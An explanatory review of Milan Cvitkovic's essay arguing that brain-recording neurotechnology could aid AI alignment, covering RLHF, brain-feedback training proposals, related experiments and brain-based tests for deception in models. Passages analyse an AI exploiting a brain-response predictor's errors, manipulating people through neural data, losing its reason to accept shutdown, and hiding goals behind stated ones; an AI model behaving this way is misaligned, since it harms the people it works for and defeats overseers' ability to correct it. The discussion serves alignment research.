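# Milan Cvitkovic's case that neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment

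## The essay, its author and the ideas it depends on

"Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment" is an essay by the neurotechnology entrepreneur Milan Cvitkovic, who published it on his website in March 2023 and linked it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. Neurotechnology covers the tools that observe or alter a nervous system directly, from brain scanners to drugs. Cvitkovic's claim is unusual because he wants better instruments for studying people, while most alignment researchers study AI models and look for better ways to train them, test them and find out what computations produce their behaviour.

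The idea has a small following. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) surveyed how neuroscience could help AI safety in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* and judged that researchers have so far underused it. They cite the essay alongside other blog posts, white papers and short presentations, and describe many of the proposals in these sources as embryonic.

Cvitkovic is a cofounder of Integral Neurotechnologies, according to his profile at the Foresight Institute, so he has a professional stake in the field he recommends. In 2022 he gave a talk in Lisbon, now online as Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*. He ranked neurotechnology joint first among the things civilisation should work on. He was more guarded about AI in particular, calling neurotechnology "not a silver bullet by any means" and expecting none of his proposals to matter within five years. He also didn't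 want anyone to cut back current work on governance, on the safety of language models or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

### Alignment and human feedback

*Positive AI* (2023), a paper on designing AI for wellbeing, compares the alignment problem to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party must get another to act in the first party's interests. With AI systems, the first difficulty is that people can seldom write down in full what they want.

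Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by having people judge examples. Raters see two answers from a language model to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to give any answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's, or 0 as it falls below. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers.

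At this stage, the language model learns about people only through those choices. One choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information and doesn't include the rater's reason for it. It also reflects what the rater liked at that moment, which may not be what they would endorse after an hour's thought. Cvitkovic is interested in what a recording of the rater's brain might add.

### Instruments for observing the brain

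In *Cause Area: Differential Neurotechnology Development* (2022), Cvitkovic defines neurotechnology to include any tool that directly observes or manipulates a nervous system from outside it. Prozac, caffeine and MRI scanners all qualify. One kind of neurotechnology, the brain-computer interface (BCI), is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer. Its best-known use is helping people with paralysis move a cursor or a prosthetic arm by thinking about it.

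The software in such a device can matter as much as the electrodes. In 2016 researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, enabled a paralysed monkey to take steps by turning activity in its cortex, the brain's outer layer, into commands for the nerves of its leg. According to MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), the advance came from the machine-learning systems that decoded the brain activity in real time, and the electrode array was no better than earlier ones.

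Recording matters more than stimulation for alignment, and each recording method involves trade-offs. The figures below come from *Cause Area* and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (Thiergart and Norman, 2023).

| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | What the person undergoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp | Centimetres, near the surface only | Milliseconds | Electrodes on the scalp |
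| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen, across the whole brain | About 1 mm | About 1 second | Time in a scanner |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume | Millimetres, with a physical limit near 0.1 mm | Milliseconds, though blood responds more slowly | In most current work, an opening or window in the skull |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Voltage at the cortex | Millimetres | Milliseconds | Surgery, with electrodes on or in the cortex |
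| Intracortical array | Firing of neurons close to each electrode | Single neurons or small groups | Tens of microseconds | Surgery, with electrodes inside the tissue |

EEG is cheap and fast, but each electrode picks up the summed activity of a large population of neurons. The two blood-based methods are indirect, because they detect the extra blood that active neurons draw. A cube of cortex one millimetre across holds tens of thousands of neurons, so even a sharp fMRI image averages over many neurons at once. A surprising amount of information survives the averaging. In the Lisbon talk, Cvitkovic described an experiment in which researchers trained a generative model on fMRI recordings, showed a person a photograph of a face, and reconstructed the face from the scan alone.

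Functional ultrasound interests people in this field because it could produce finer images than fMRI, using a device small enough to wear or implant. But the skull blocks much of the sound and distorts the rest. Caltech's *Ultrasound Enables Less-Invasive Brain–Machine Interfaces* presents the method as much less invasive than implanted electrodes, which is fair with regard to brain tissue. However, when a Caltech-led team imaged a patient playing video games and the guitar, the sound went in through a cranial prosthesis that served as a window. The engineers in Ingenia's *Could brain imaging become as routine as ultrasound scans?* hope to correct the distortion with algorithms from oil and gas exploration. In June 2026 the American laboratory Aleph Neuro released an ultrasound image of the fine blood vessels in a living human brain, made through the intact skull, with colours showing the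 speed of flow. The image, reproduced in noze's *Aleph Neuro*, maps vessels, and tracking the activity of neurons through bone is a further step.

Implanted electrodes come closest to the neurons. INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, which makes graphene arrays for the surface of the cortex, fits 1,024 electrodes into an area smaller than a fingertip. Arrays that penetrate the tissue have hundreds to thousands of channels, while a human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons. Inserting these arrays also kills cells. The neuroscientist Markus Meister's "butcher number" is the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. A commenter on Thiergart and Norman's write-up puts it at about 200 for the Utah array, long the standard device in human research, and about 2.5 for the slimmer Neuropixels probe, which surgeons have used in few people. A patient who cannot speak or move may reasonably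 accept that damage, but it is much harder to ask a healthy volunteer to accept it so that someone can record their moral judgments.

### From the 2022 post to the essay

An earlier forum post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, had connected brain recordings with alignment before Cvitkovic did. It suggests that someone answering questions for half an hour would generate far more training data with a BCI than without one. It also reports that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked how much of that data would be meaningful once the noise was removed.

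Cvitkovic published his own long treatment of the subject in August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He submitted a shorter version to a prize competition run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Only part of the post is about AI. He also gives a good deal of space to the study of consciousness and to relieving suffering, and he calculates that neurological and psychiatric disorders account for about 21 per cent of the global burden of disease.

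He proposes "differential neurotechnology development", which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before the others. He thinks the order matters because people will find it hard to refuse a useful device with a bad side effect. He imagines one that raises its user's earnings but slightly lowers their empathy. A government could also use neurotechnology to monitor or change its citizens' values.

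The same device can have both beneficial and harmful uses. Cvitkovic suggests in the post that accurate lie detection could help people coordinate on AI safety, because the companies that control the necessary hardware could sell only to customers who had verifiably committed not to build certain risky systems. In Lisbon, he said he would not advocate giving authoritarian governments perfect lie detectors. Permitting the first use while preventing the second requires rules about who may use lie detectors, which building them early does not provide. Cvitkovic does also call for good governance.

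Cvitkovic estimated that the world spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience, including about $4 billion on developing non-drug neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord. Almost none of that $4 billion had differential development as a stated goal. He thought a new donor could start small, with under $100,000 for forecasting research, a similar sum for a patent pool, and up to millions of dollars a year for each company or research organisation that built a device.

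Private investors have since put money into neurotechnology. The newsletter *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) lists valuations for four BCI companies, with Neuralink at $9 billion, Science at $1.5 billion, Synchron at about $1 billion and Merge Labs at $850 million. Valuations reflect what investors think a company is worth, so they don't compare directly with yearly spending, and they don't resolve Cvitkovic's complaint, which was about what the money is for. The same issue reports that Intel and the start-up Echo Neurotechnologies plan to develop algorithms trained on brain activity. Cvitkovic listed a related danger in 2022, that insights from neuroscience might speed up AI in general without making it safer.

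The January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment was a modest affair: 16 technical researchers and specialists, for two hours. It followed a Foresight Institute meeting in Paris the previous November. David Dalrymple gave the keynote, and the participants then sorted their ideas into six clusters:

- BCIs to extract human knowledge, including knowledge of values
- neurotechnology to enhance people generally
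- research on how humans come to have values
- "cyborgism", the interleaving of human and AI thinking
- whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that person would
- BCIs that supply a reward signal for training AI

Small groups ranked the clusters by feasibility, development time and likely effect on alignment. They generally thought the approaches likely to help most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Nobody chose to join the group on cost, so the organisers did that ranking themselves. The rankings are quick opinions from people who already took the subject seriously, and are most useful as an overview of the options. Thiergart and Norman thank Cvitkovic for comments on a draft of the write-up, but do not say whether he attended. The write-up appeared in May 2023, two months after his essay.

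The 2022 post also had readers outside the AI forums. Wen (2024) drew on it for a careers article about neurotechnology, but raised the possibility that it would be better to work first on aligning transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, and then let that AI develop technology that benefits humanity.

### Measuring people, enhancing them and merging them with machines

Two of the workshop's clusters, enhancement and cyborgism, belong to arguments that are easy to confuse with the essay's. The argument for enhancement is that neurotechnology could change people so that they cope better with AI. Cvitkovic's examples in 2022 included better impulse control and a device that warns its user of a cognitive bias. Enhancement has to alter brains safely, and it has to alter a great many of them if the goal is a wiser society. Measurement requires less, because a limited group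 of volunteers could supply the recordings and the work could succeed without making any of them smarter.

"Merging" people with AI means joining the two into one working system, for instance with a living brain choosing the goals and software doing the rest. Neuralink has called this a long-term aim. Merge Labs, whose name suggests something similar, received $250 million from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*. Cvitkovic is lukewarm about the idea. He said in the Lisbon talk that nobody quite knows how such a hybrid would work and that most people expect pure AI systems to outcompete it, though it might be useful in the early stages.

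The two ideas also carry different risks. A device that can stimulate a brain gives a hostile AI system a way to influence its wearer. Cvitkovic thinks instruments that only record would avoid most of this danger, though not all, since a manipulative system could use the recordings to check whether its persuasion was working. If readers confuse measurement with enhancement or merging, it is partly because the AI section of his *Cause Area* covers all three.

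### The argument in steps

The essay makes its case in numbered propositions, with numbered reasons under them. One reader's reply on LessWrong discusses the second reason under Proposition 1, which concerns how to tell whether an AI model is performing a mental operation known from people. The version of the argument below is reconstructed from the 2022 post, the Lisbon talk and published responses to the essay.

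1. To align an AI system, developers need facts about people: what people value, and what a word like "deception" refers to when someone goes looking for deception inside a model.
2. These facts depend on what happens in human brains, and speech, voting and introspection give only partial access to them.
3. Neuroscience could supply more of them, and what mainly holds neuroscience back is its tools.
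4. So better tools for observing the brain would help with alignment, and people should start building them now.

Cvitkovic defends the second step by calling the brain "empirically the ultimate arbiter of morality", and he invites anyone who disagrees to consider which organ is doing the disagreeing. This reply establishes only that moral opinions have causes in the brain. The second step also requires that a recording of those causes be a better guide than asking the person, which the reply doesn't show.

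A reader on LessWrong objected to the third step, arguing that alignment by this route would need theories of how the brain works, and that more data alone will not produce them. Cvitkovic said in the Lisbon talk that tools are the main bottleneck, so better neuroscience would need better neurotechnology. The disagreement is partly about what to fund first. If the reader is right, a donor should pay for theorists as well as devices.

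If the four steps hold, they show that neurotechnology would be useful. It is critical only if alignment is likely to fail, or to go much worse, without facts that only brain recordings can supply, and if the instruments will arrive while those facts can still make a difference. In 2022 Cvitkovic claimed little more than usefulness. He wrote that neurotechnology deserved consideration in a portfolio of safety efforts, mostly because it draws on biomedical engineers and neurobiologists and so takes few people away from other AI safety research. He also thought blanket speculation about its risks and benefits was of limited value.

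## Brain data as evidence of what people value

Developers currently learn about people's values from what people say, how they vote and how they rate a model's answers. This evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and it reflects haste, politeness and the wish to look good as well as sincere belief. Cvitkovic hoped that better brain-recording instruments could capture evidence of values that people never express.

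In *Cause Area* he described how data on moral judgments and subjective wellbeing might help. A device might detect a person's moral intuition, or their uncertainty about it, without their having to put it into words. He imagined people wearing such a device in daily life to record their reactions, along with smart glasses to record the situations they were reacting to. He also hoped that brain imaging could separate moral judgment from motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they already want. Subjective wellbeing is how good a person's life feels to them. People remember and predict their own wellbeing badly, and Cvitkovic suggested that an accurate measure of it could form part of what an AI system optimises.

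Robert Long had already made a similar case in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*. He was interested in the quality of the data as well as the quantity. A model trained only on people's sentences may learn to produce them using concepts no human uses. If the training data also recorded the thinking behind each sentence, the model might learn to use more human concepts. Long also thought a BCI could give a richer signal of approval than yes or no. A commenter imagined an answer that scored 4 out of 10 on approval, 6 on cringiness and 7 on funniness, and doubted that anyone could introspect along fifteen such scales at once. The commenter also noted, however, that some of the relevant brain regions are deep and hard to record from, and wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions would do instead.

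Long did not settle whether brain signals would be much better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10. Mineault and colleagues proposed that brain data is worth using when it costs less than behavioural data or when it contains information that behaviour can't reveal. Clicks are far cheaper to collect than brain recordings, so for now the case for brain data depends on its containing such information.

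### How a neural signal would enter training

In RLHF, the reward model learns from pairs of answers by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores disagree with the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score equally, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over many comparisons. The loss is calculated the same way whether the rater struggled with the choice or made it instantly.

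Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding brain recordings at this stage and calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a Swiss company, so has a commercial interest in the idea. Donoso reasons that everything people write or say originates in brain activity, so a recording may include information their words leave out.

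Most of the signals Donoso proposes using come from brain regions involved in valuation. The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responds to expected reward. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracks how much a person values an option and how confident they are. The neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex tracks the size of a reward and what someone would pay for it. Donoso suggests that developers could give less weight to a rater's choice when the rater's brain activity indicated low confidence, or use signs of surprise to pick out answers that need closer review. They could also train the reward model to predict brain responses as well as ratings.

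Donoso works out one version mathematically. Training would adjust the language model to maximise

J = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

where E denotes an average over requests x and the answers y that the language model generates. The first term is the usual reward-model score. B is a single number derived from valuation-related brain activity, and α sets its weight. In the last term, π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y to request x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a fixed reference model. This term, weighted by β, discourages the language model from drifting too far from the reference. Without α·B, the formula is ordinary RLHF.

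During training, though, the language model produces many answers that no one reads, so there is no brain response to measure. Donoso proposes training a second model on recordings to predict the response. B would then usually be a prediction, and the language model would be trained to score well on two imperfect models of people instead of one. Suppose α is 0.5, and the reward model scores answer P 0.8 points above answer Q, while the predicted brain response is 2 points higher for Q. If the last term is the same for both, Q's total score is 0.2 points higher. Favoring Q improves the language model if the raters missed something good about Q, but makes it worse if Q is merely more flattering.

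Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little and that fMRI would be expensive, but several of the signals on the list come from deep regions that EEG mostly can't reach. Donoso hopes that software will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG, which would help only to the extent that the scalp signal contains information about activity in those regions.

A companion proposal, "chain of thought from human brain", applies the same idea to reasoning. Recordings from people solving problems would show when they had begun to doubt a line of thought, and training would penalise a model for continuing with similar reasoning. Donoso presents both methods as theory and has tested neither. Nobody knows how many recordings the methods would need. Donoso recommends starting with existing models that predict brain activity, then adding EEG to rating sessions that developers already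 plan to run.

### How much a weak signal is worth

A neural signal can carry information about which of two answers is better without changing which one a developer should choose. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 75% of the time and a neural signal identifies it 60% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 45% of cases (0.75 × 0.60) and both are wrong in 10% (0.25 × 0.40), so they agree in 55%. When they agree, they are right about 82% of the time (45/55). When they disagree, the rater is still right 67% of the time, so the developer should always go with the rater. Accuracy therefore stays at 75%, and the developer learns only which of the rater's choices are more likely to be right.

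| Neural signal | How often it agrees with the vote | Vote is right when they agree | Vote is right when they disagree | Best achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, independent errors | 55% | 82% | 67% | 75% |
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 65% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| Right 60% of the time, a noisy copy of the vote | 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If a rater's vote is right 75% of the time, a brain signal that is right 80% of the time should overturn it when the two disagree. A signal less accurate than the vote could still be useful, because a developer could give more weight to the votes it supports or send the others to a second rater. But adding raters is a strong alternative that needs no brain data. If three people are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 84% of the time.

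Shared errors reduce the gain and can eliminate it. In the last row of the table, the signal matches the vote 70% of the time whether the vote is right or wrong. The signal is still right 60% of the time overall, but its agreement with the vote is no evidence of whether the vote is correct. Shared errors are likely when one person produces both the vote and the signal. A confident, well-written falsehood may win the rater's vote and produce a feeling of approval for the same reason.

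### Experiments with neural feedback

The experiment closest to RLHB used EEG to guide image generators. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had ten healthy volunteers each judge 130 images made from written prompts. They saw each prompt with its image, then pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Using two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, the best decoder predicted the choice with 80.7% accuracy. The researchers had balanced the data between the two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

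They then used the decoder in a feedback loop. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied users rose from 65% to 92%, and the average rating rose from 3.67 to 4.16 out of 5. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older model, the share rose from 3% to 28%.

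These gains are large, but they are measured from the first image to the final one, and the system used the EEG only to decide whether to try again. The language model chose what to change, and its rewriting might have improved the images just as much if a button press or a coin toss had triggered it. Donoso cites the experiment as possible early evidence for using neural signals in alignment, but the loop left the image generators' weights unchanged, so the experiment did not test whether such signals can train a model.

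The decoder learned to predict a button press, so its 80.7% accuracy measures how well it reproduces people's stated ratings. If those ratings matched people's considered preferences 75% of the time, and the decoder reproduced matching and non-matching ratings equally well, it would match the considered preferences only about 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to rate each image twice and excluded trials where the two ratings differed. This was a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removed ambivalent cases, where a brain recording might have added the most information to the rating.

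Robotics researchers have also used neural signals in training itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) uses error-related potentials, EEG responses that occur when someone notices a mistake. A decoder estimated the probability of such a response, and a simulated robot arm received a higher reward when that probability was low. The arm learned better than it did with only occasional rewards from the task, and often performed nearly as well as it did with a detailed reward designed by hand. The EEG recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. They had never watched Kim's simulated arm, so the experiment didn't measure anyone's opinion of its behavior.

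Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot as it picked up and placed a cube. The recordings came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. A decoder used them to classify each robot action as optimal or not, and the researchers fed its output into different parts of the learning algorithm. Adding it to the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring worked best. Adding it to the reward itself made little or no difference. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the improvement shrank, which suggests that the neural signal caused it.

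Donoso's formula adds the neural signal to the reward, which helped in Kim's experiment but made little difference in this one. The two experiments used different algorithms and recordings, so neither result is much evidence about language models. Santaniello and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation that matters more for alignment. Their labels recorded whether the robot's action was close to optimal, and they assumed that the participants would have judged it the same way. Researchers can calculate a standard of success for moving a cube, but they have no such standard for checking a decoder of moral judgments.

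### Approval now and values on reflection

Someone trying to give up smoking may have a strong reward response to a cigarette they wish they didn't want. A system that treated the response as the person's real preference would offer them the cigarette. Donoso sees an advantage in some valuation processes being automatic, because this gives them a degree of objectivity that deliberate ratings lack. But cravings and prejudices are automatic too, and people often reject them on reflection.

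Brain signals of value are ambiguous. According to Donoso, activity in the ventral striatum accompanies expected reward, but also novelty, mental and physical effort, and the confirmation of a new rule during reasoning. Self-control changes the value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. An increase in activity could therefore mean that an answer was good, surprising or hard to evaluate. Donoso accepts that it is difficult to infer a mental process from an active brain region, and suggests recording several regions together to tell the possibilities apart.

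Cvitkovic's hope of separating moral judgment from motivated reasoning faces a related problem. To train a decoder to tell them apart, researchers need correctly labeled examples of each, and the obvious source of labels is what people report about themselves. Long raised a version of this problem when he wrote that someone would have to "ground" BCI signals in actual sentiments. Researchers could record people's brain activity while they judge a case quickly, ask them to judge it again after a week's reflection, and test whether the recording predicts the second judgment better than the first answer does. If it did, the recording would contain something about considered values that the first answer missed. None of the experiments above tried this.

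In *Cause Area* Cvitkovic conceded that "human values" may not be a well-defined concept, in which case alignment may not be a well-posed task. He added that such values might belong to groups and even contradict those of individuals, so they might not be recoverable from any one brain. One response he suggested was to model many people's judgments separately and have the models act as a "moral parliament".

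The same vagueness affects the methods that brain data would supplement. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, analysed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a substitute. A bias towards preferences is unsurprising, because the sample came from papers citing four well-known works on training models with human feedback, but that is the approach RLHB extends. In Donoso's formula, the brain signal becomes one more number for the model to maximise, and developers still have to decide whose signals to count and what to do when they conflict.

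### Gaming the measure and manipulating the person

Measured wellbeing is a riskier target than moral judgment because it is tempting to maximise directly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. An AI system with a wellbeing score to maximise could keep people in a pleasant state while their relationships and projects deteriorated, or find inputs that raised the score without making anyone feel better. Cvitkovic wrote that such an approach would have to avoid both Goodhart effects and wireheading, the direct manipulation of the brain's pleasure or motivation systems, but he did not explain how.

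A version of the problem can arise in RLHB even if the model has no access to anyone's brain. Because the language model would train against predicted responses, it could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The β term limits how far the model can drift in doing so, and new brain recordings could expose some of those mistakes. Developers already face this difficulty with ordinary reward models. Brain data would help if the brain-response predictor and the ordinary reward model made different mistakes, since an answer that exploited one might score poorly on the other.

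A system could also use neural data to change what people want. A commenter on *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, a question posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the whole approach because it gives unaligned AI systems access to people's neural states. Cvitkovic gave the example of a device that curbs impulsive behaviour. An AI system that took control of it could make government officials more inclined to take risks or retaliate, and so escalate a conflict. He partly countered this concern by suggesting that an AI capable of such manipulation might be intelligent enough not to need the device.

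Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) worry about devices that both interpret brain signals and act on them, because users can't see how the device reads their signals and may not notice when it is influencing them. Two consumer headbands, from Earable Neuroscience and Elemind, already do a simple version of this by monitoring a sleeper's EEG and playing sounds in response. The paper proposes giving such systems the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that doctors and lawyers owe their clients, and building these duties into the software as well as the law.

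Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe the limits of present systems. Decoding someone's intended words from fMRI takes hours of training data and the person's cooperation, and yields only a paraphrase. Cheap EEG headsets give rough estimates of stress or focus, which muscle movements easily disrupt. Covertly reading a particular person's values is therefore a distant prospect.

Manipulating people on average may work with much noisier brain data than manipulating a particular person would. Donoso argues that AI training can use statistics from a group of people, so it can tolerate more noise than a device that must work for each user. The same applies to persuasion. A propagandist could use a model that predicted which sentences trigger a reward response in most people's brains, without the targets ever wearing a sensor. Using only instruments that record would not remove this risk,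 because recordings are enough to train the model.

### Data without a theory

The LessWrong reader who commented under *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* that neuroscience mattered more than instruments wanted it to help achieve coherent extrapolated volition. This is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. Around 2010, the reader had expected neuroscientists to help work out what that would be, and had predicted that a research community would have a draft of suitable values before human-level AI arrived. By the time of Cvitkovic's essay, the reader thought this approach had not been pursued. The comment recommended searching mainstream neuroscience for theories that could guide the work, and received the reply "Agree!"

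A brain recording captures how a person responds now, with their present knowledge and mood, while extrapolated volition concerns how they would respond under conditions that have never occurred. Getting from one to the other requires a theory of how people form and revise their values, and of which revisions count as improvements. Neuroscience could help explain how values form and change, but which changes are improvements depends on what people ought to value, and that can't be determined from brain data alone.

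More data could even make a badly designed system less safe. A commenter on Long's post gave the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI treats a person's goals as unknown and infers them from the person's behaviour. Such a system has a reason to let the person switch it off, because it can learn about those goals from the person's decision. If brain data let it predict that decision accurately, it would learn nothing new from the decision and would lose its reason to defer. If its model of the person's goals were also wrong, it would have lost the correction it needed. The commenter concluded that researchers should want learning methods backed by principled arguments that more data leads to better outcomes.

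The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and rejected the assumption that alignment is difficult because AI models would struggle to understand human values. Language models can already describe what people care about in detail. A system could understand human values very well and still pursue other goals because its training rewarded them. Brain data could help with that problem only if it improved the reward, as RLHB is meant to do, or helped researchers recognise when a model's goals differ from its stated ones.

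## Using human brains to define deception and belief in AI

To recognise when a model's real goals differ from its stated ones, researchers need to be able to tell when it is deceiving them. The second reason under the essay's first proposition concerns what a word like "deception" should mean when they look for it inside a model. In four premises:

1. Making AI safe requires knowing whether a model performs certain mental operations, such as deceiving someone.
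2. Finding out requires a definition of the operation precise enough to apply to a model's computations.
3. The concept comes from people, so the best test of a definition is whether it works in people.
4. Testing it in people requires better measurements of the human brain.

Premises 2 and 3 follow a summary by Joseph Emerson, who replied to the essay on LessWrong. Premises 1 and 4 are reconstructions that connect the argument to safety and neurotechnology.

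*Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*, a research proposal that credits Cvitkovic with many of its ideas, develops the argument further. Lying involves saying something one believes to be false, and according to the proposal, nobody can establish what a system believes from its behaviour alone. Another reason to study people, the proposal argues, is that they are a general intelligence researchers can already examine, so a method for reading beliefs should work on them before anyone relies on it to align a powerful AI.

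### A definition of lying and how to test it

One possible definition is that a system lies if one of its internal states registers a claim as false, but the system asserts the claim anyway because it expects a listener to believe it. The internal state counts as a belief only if it also guides the system's other choices.

Researchers could test this definition in people with a simple game. A participant sees a coin go under the right-hand cup and tells an opponent where it is. The participant wins money if the opponent picks the wrong cup. The participant also places a private bet on the coin's location, which reveals what they believe. The researchers train a decoder on brain recordings from rounds in which the participant has no reason to lie, then apply it unchanged to the following cases.

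| Situation | Statement | Does it depend on whether the opponent seems trusting? | A lie under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "Right" | No | No |
| Honest mistake, after someone secretly moves the coin | "Right" | No | No |
| Reading a false line aloud on instruction | "Left" | No | No |
| Freely chosen lie | "Left" | Yes | Yes |
| Telling the truth in the hope that the opponent won't believe it | "Right" | Yes | No |

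The participant believes the coin is on the right in all five cases, so the decoder should indicate "right" every time. Disrupting the brain activity the decoder relies on should also change the private bet. If the decoder switched to "left" whenever the participant said "left", it would be tracking speech, and researchers would have no evidence of a separate belief state. In the last row, the participant deceives without lying. According to the proposal, people can mislead others with true statements, so even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception.

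A language model can play the same game in text. Researchers would train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) on honest rounds and check whether it still indicated "right" when the model said "left". They could then replay the round with a suspicious opponent, or alter the activations directly and see whether the bet changed. Both are much easier with a model than with a person.

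The proposal recommends starting with a probe that already exists. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022, and it needs no labels saying which statements are true. It takes a statement and its negation, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals", and estimates from the model's activations the probability that each is true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

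loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second when neither is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but uninformative, and give a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues found that the probe's predictions stayed accurate even when the model's answers were false. However, any feature that flips between a statement and its negation can produce a low loss, so a low loss doesn't show that the probe has found a belief.

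The proposal would therefore apply CCS to high-resolution fMRI recordings of people, whose beliefs researchers can usually learn by asking. If CCS worked, that would suggest it finds something related to belief. A failure would be harder to interpret, because CCS might be flawed, human brains might not encode truth in a form that a simple probe can read, or fMRI might be too coarse. Better instruments could rule out the last explanation, which is a good reason for anyone who accepts premise 3 to accept premise 4 as well.

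### What brain studies of lying have found

Neural lie detection has mostly relied on a different idea of lying. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, it assumes that the truth is the natural answer, that a liar has to inhibit it, and that fMRI can detect the resulting conflict. But inhibition isn't a reliable sign of lying even in people. In an experiment with 32 adults described in *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions*, activity in inhibition-related brain regions identified infrequent liars but not frequent ones, perhaps because people who lie often have little to inhibit.

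Brain activity also varies with the kind of lie. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Lying about the Valence of Affective Pictures*, asked 13 men to lie about whether pictures were positive or negative, and found that the activity associated with lying differed between the two kinds of picture. Ding, Du and colleagues (2012), in *The Neural Correlates of Identity Faking and Concealment*, found that concealing one's own name and faking another engaged different regions. It would therefore be hard to define even human lying as activity in particular regions. The three-part definition avoids this problem because it doesn't specify where in the brain a belief must be.

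Accuracy figures for lie detection should be compared with care, because studies measure different things. People can tell a stranger's lies from truths only about 54% of the time, according to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*. A classifier in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* reached 98.61%, but it distinguished opportunities to lie for one's own benefit from opportunities to lie for someone else's, not lies from truths. The concealed information test uses EEG to detect whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. According to *An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game*, suspects can defeat this test by concentrating on irrelevant items, and innocent people who happen to know the details can fail it.

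Most of these experiments also use the wrong kind of lie. *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that participants usually lie because the experimenter told them to, and they risk nothing by doing so. In the coin game, an instructed lie would be reading a false line aloud. Some newer studies let participants choose whether to lie. *Artificial neural network models*, for example, used light-based brain recordings to classify spontaneous lies in an interactive game.

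Researchers therefore don't yet have a validated standard for lying, based on human brains, that they could apply to AI. Cvitkovic attributes this to weak tools, but that is only part of the reason. A better scanner would not make instructed lies equivalent to real ones or stop a suspect from thinking about something else.

### Defining deception by behaviour

Emerson agreed that researchers who want to know whether a model performs a human mental operation should test their definition of it in humans. But he doubted premise 1, that safety depends on the answer. Deception can instead be defined as systematically causing false beliefs for some end other than the truth. Emerson took this definition from a published paper, and it assumes nothing about a model's own beliefs or intentions. Researchers could find the internal operations that produce this behaviour and change the model so that it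 stops. That might require something like a cognitive science for AI, but researchers would not have to check whether those operations match anything in a human brain.

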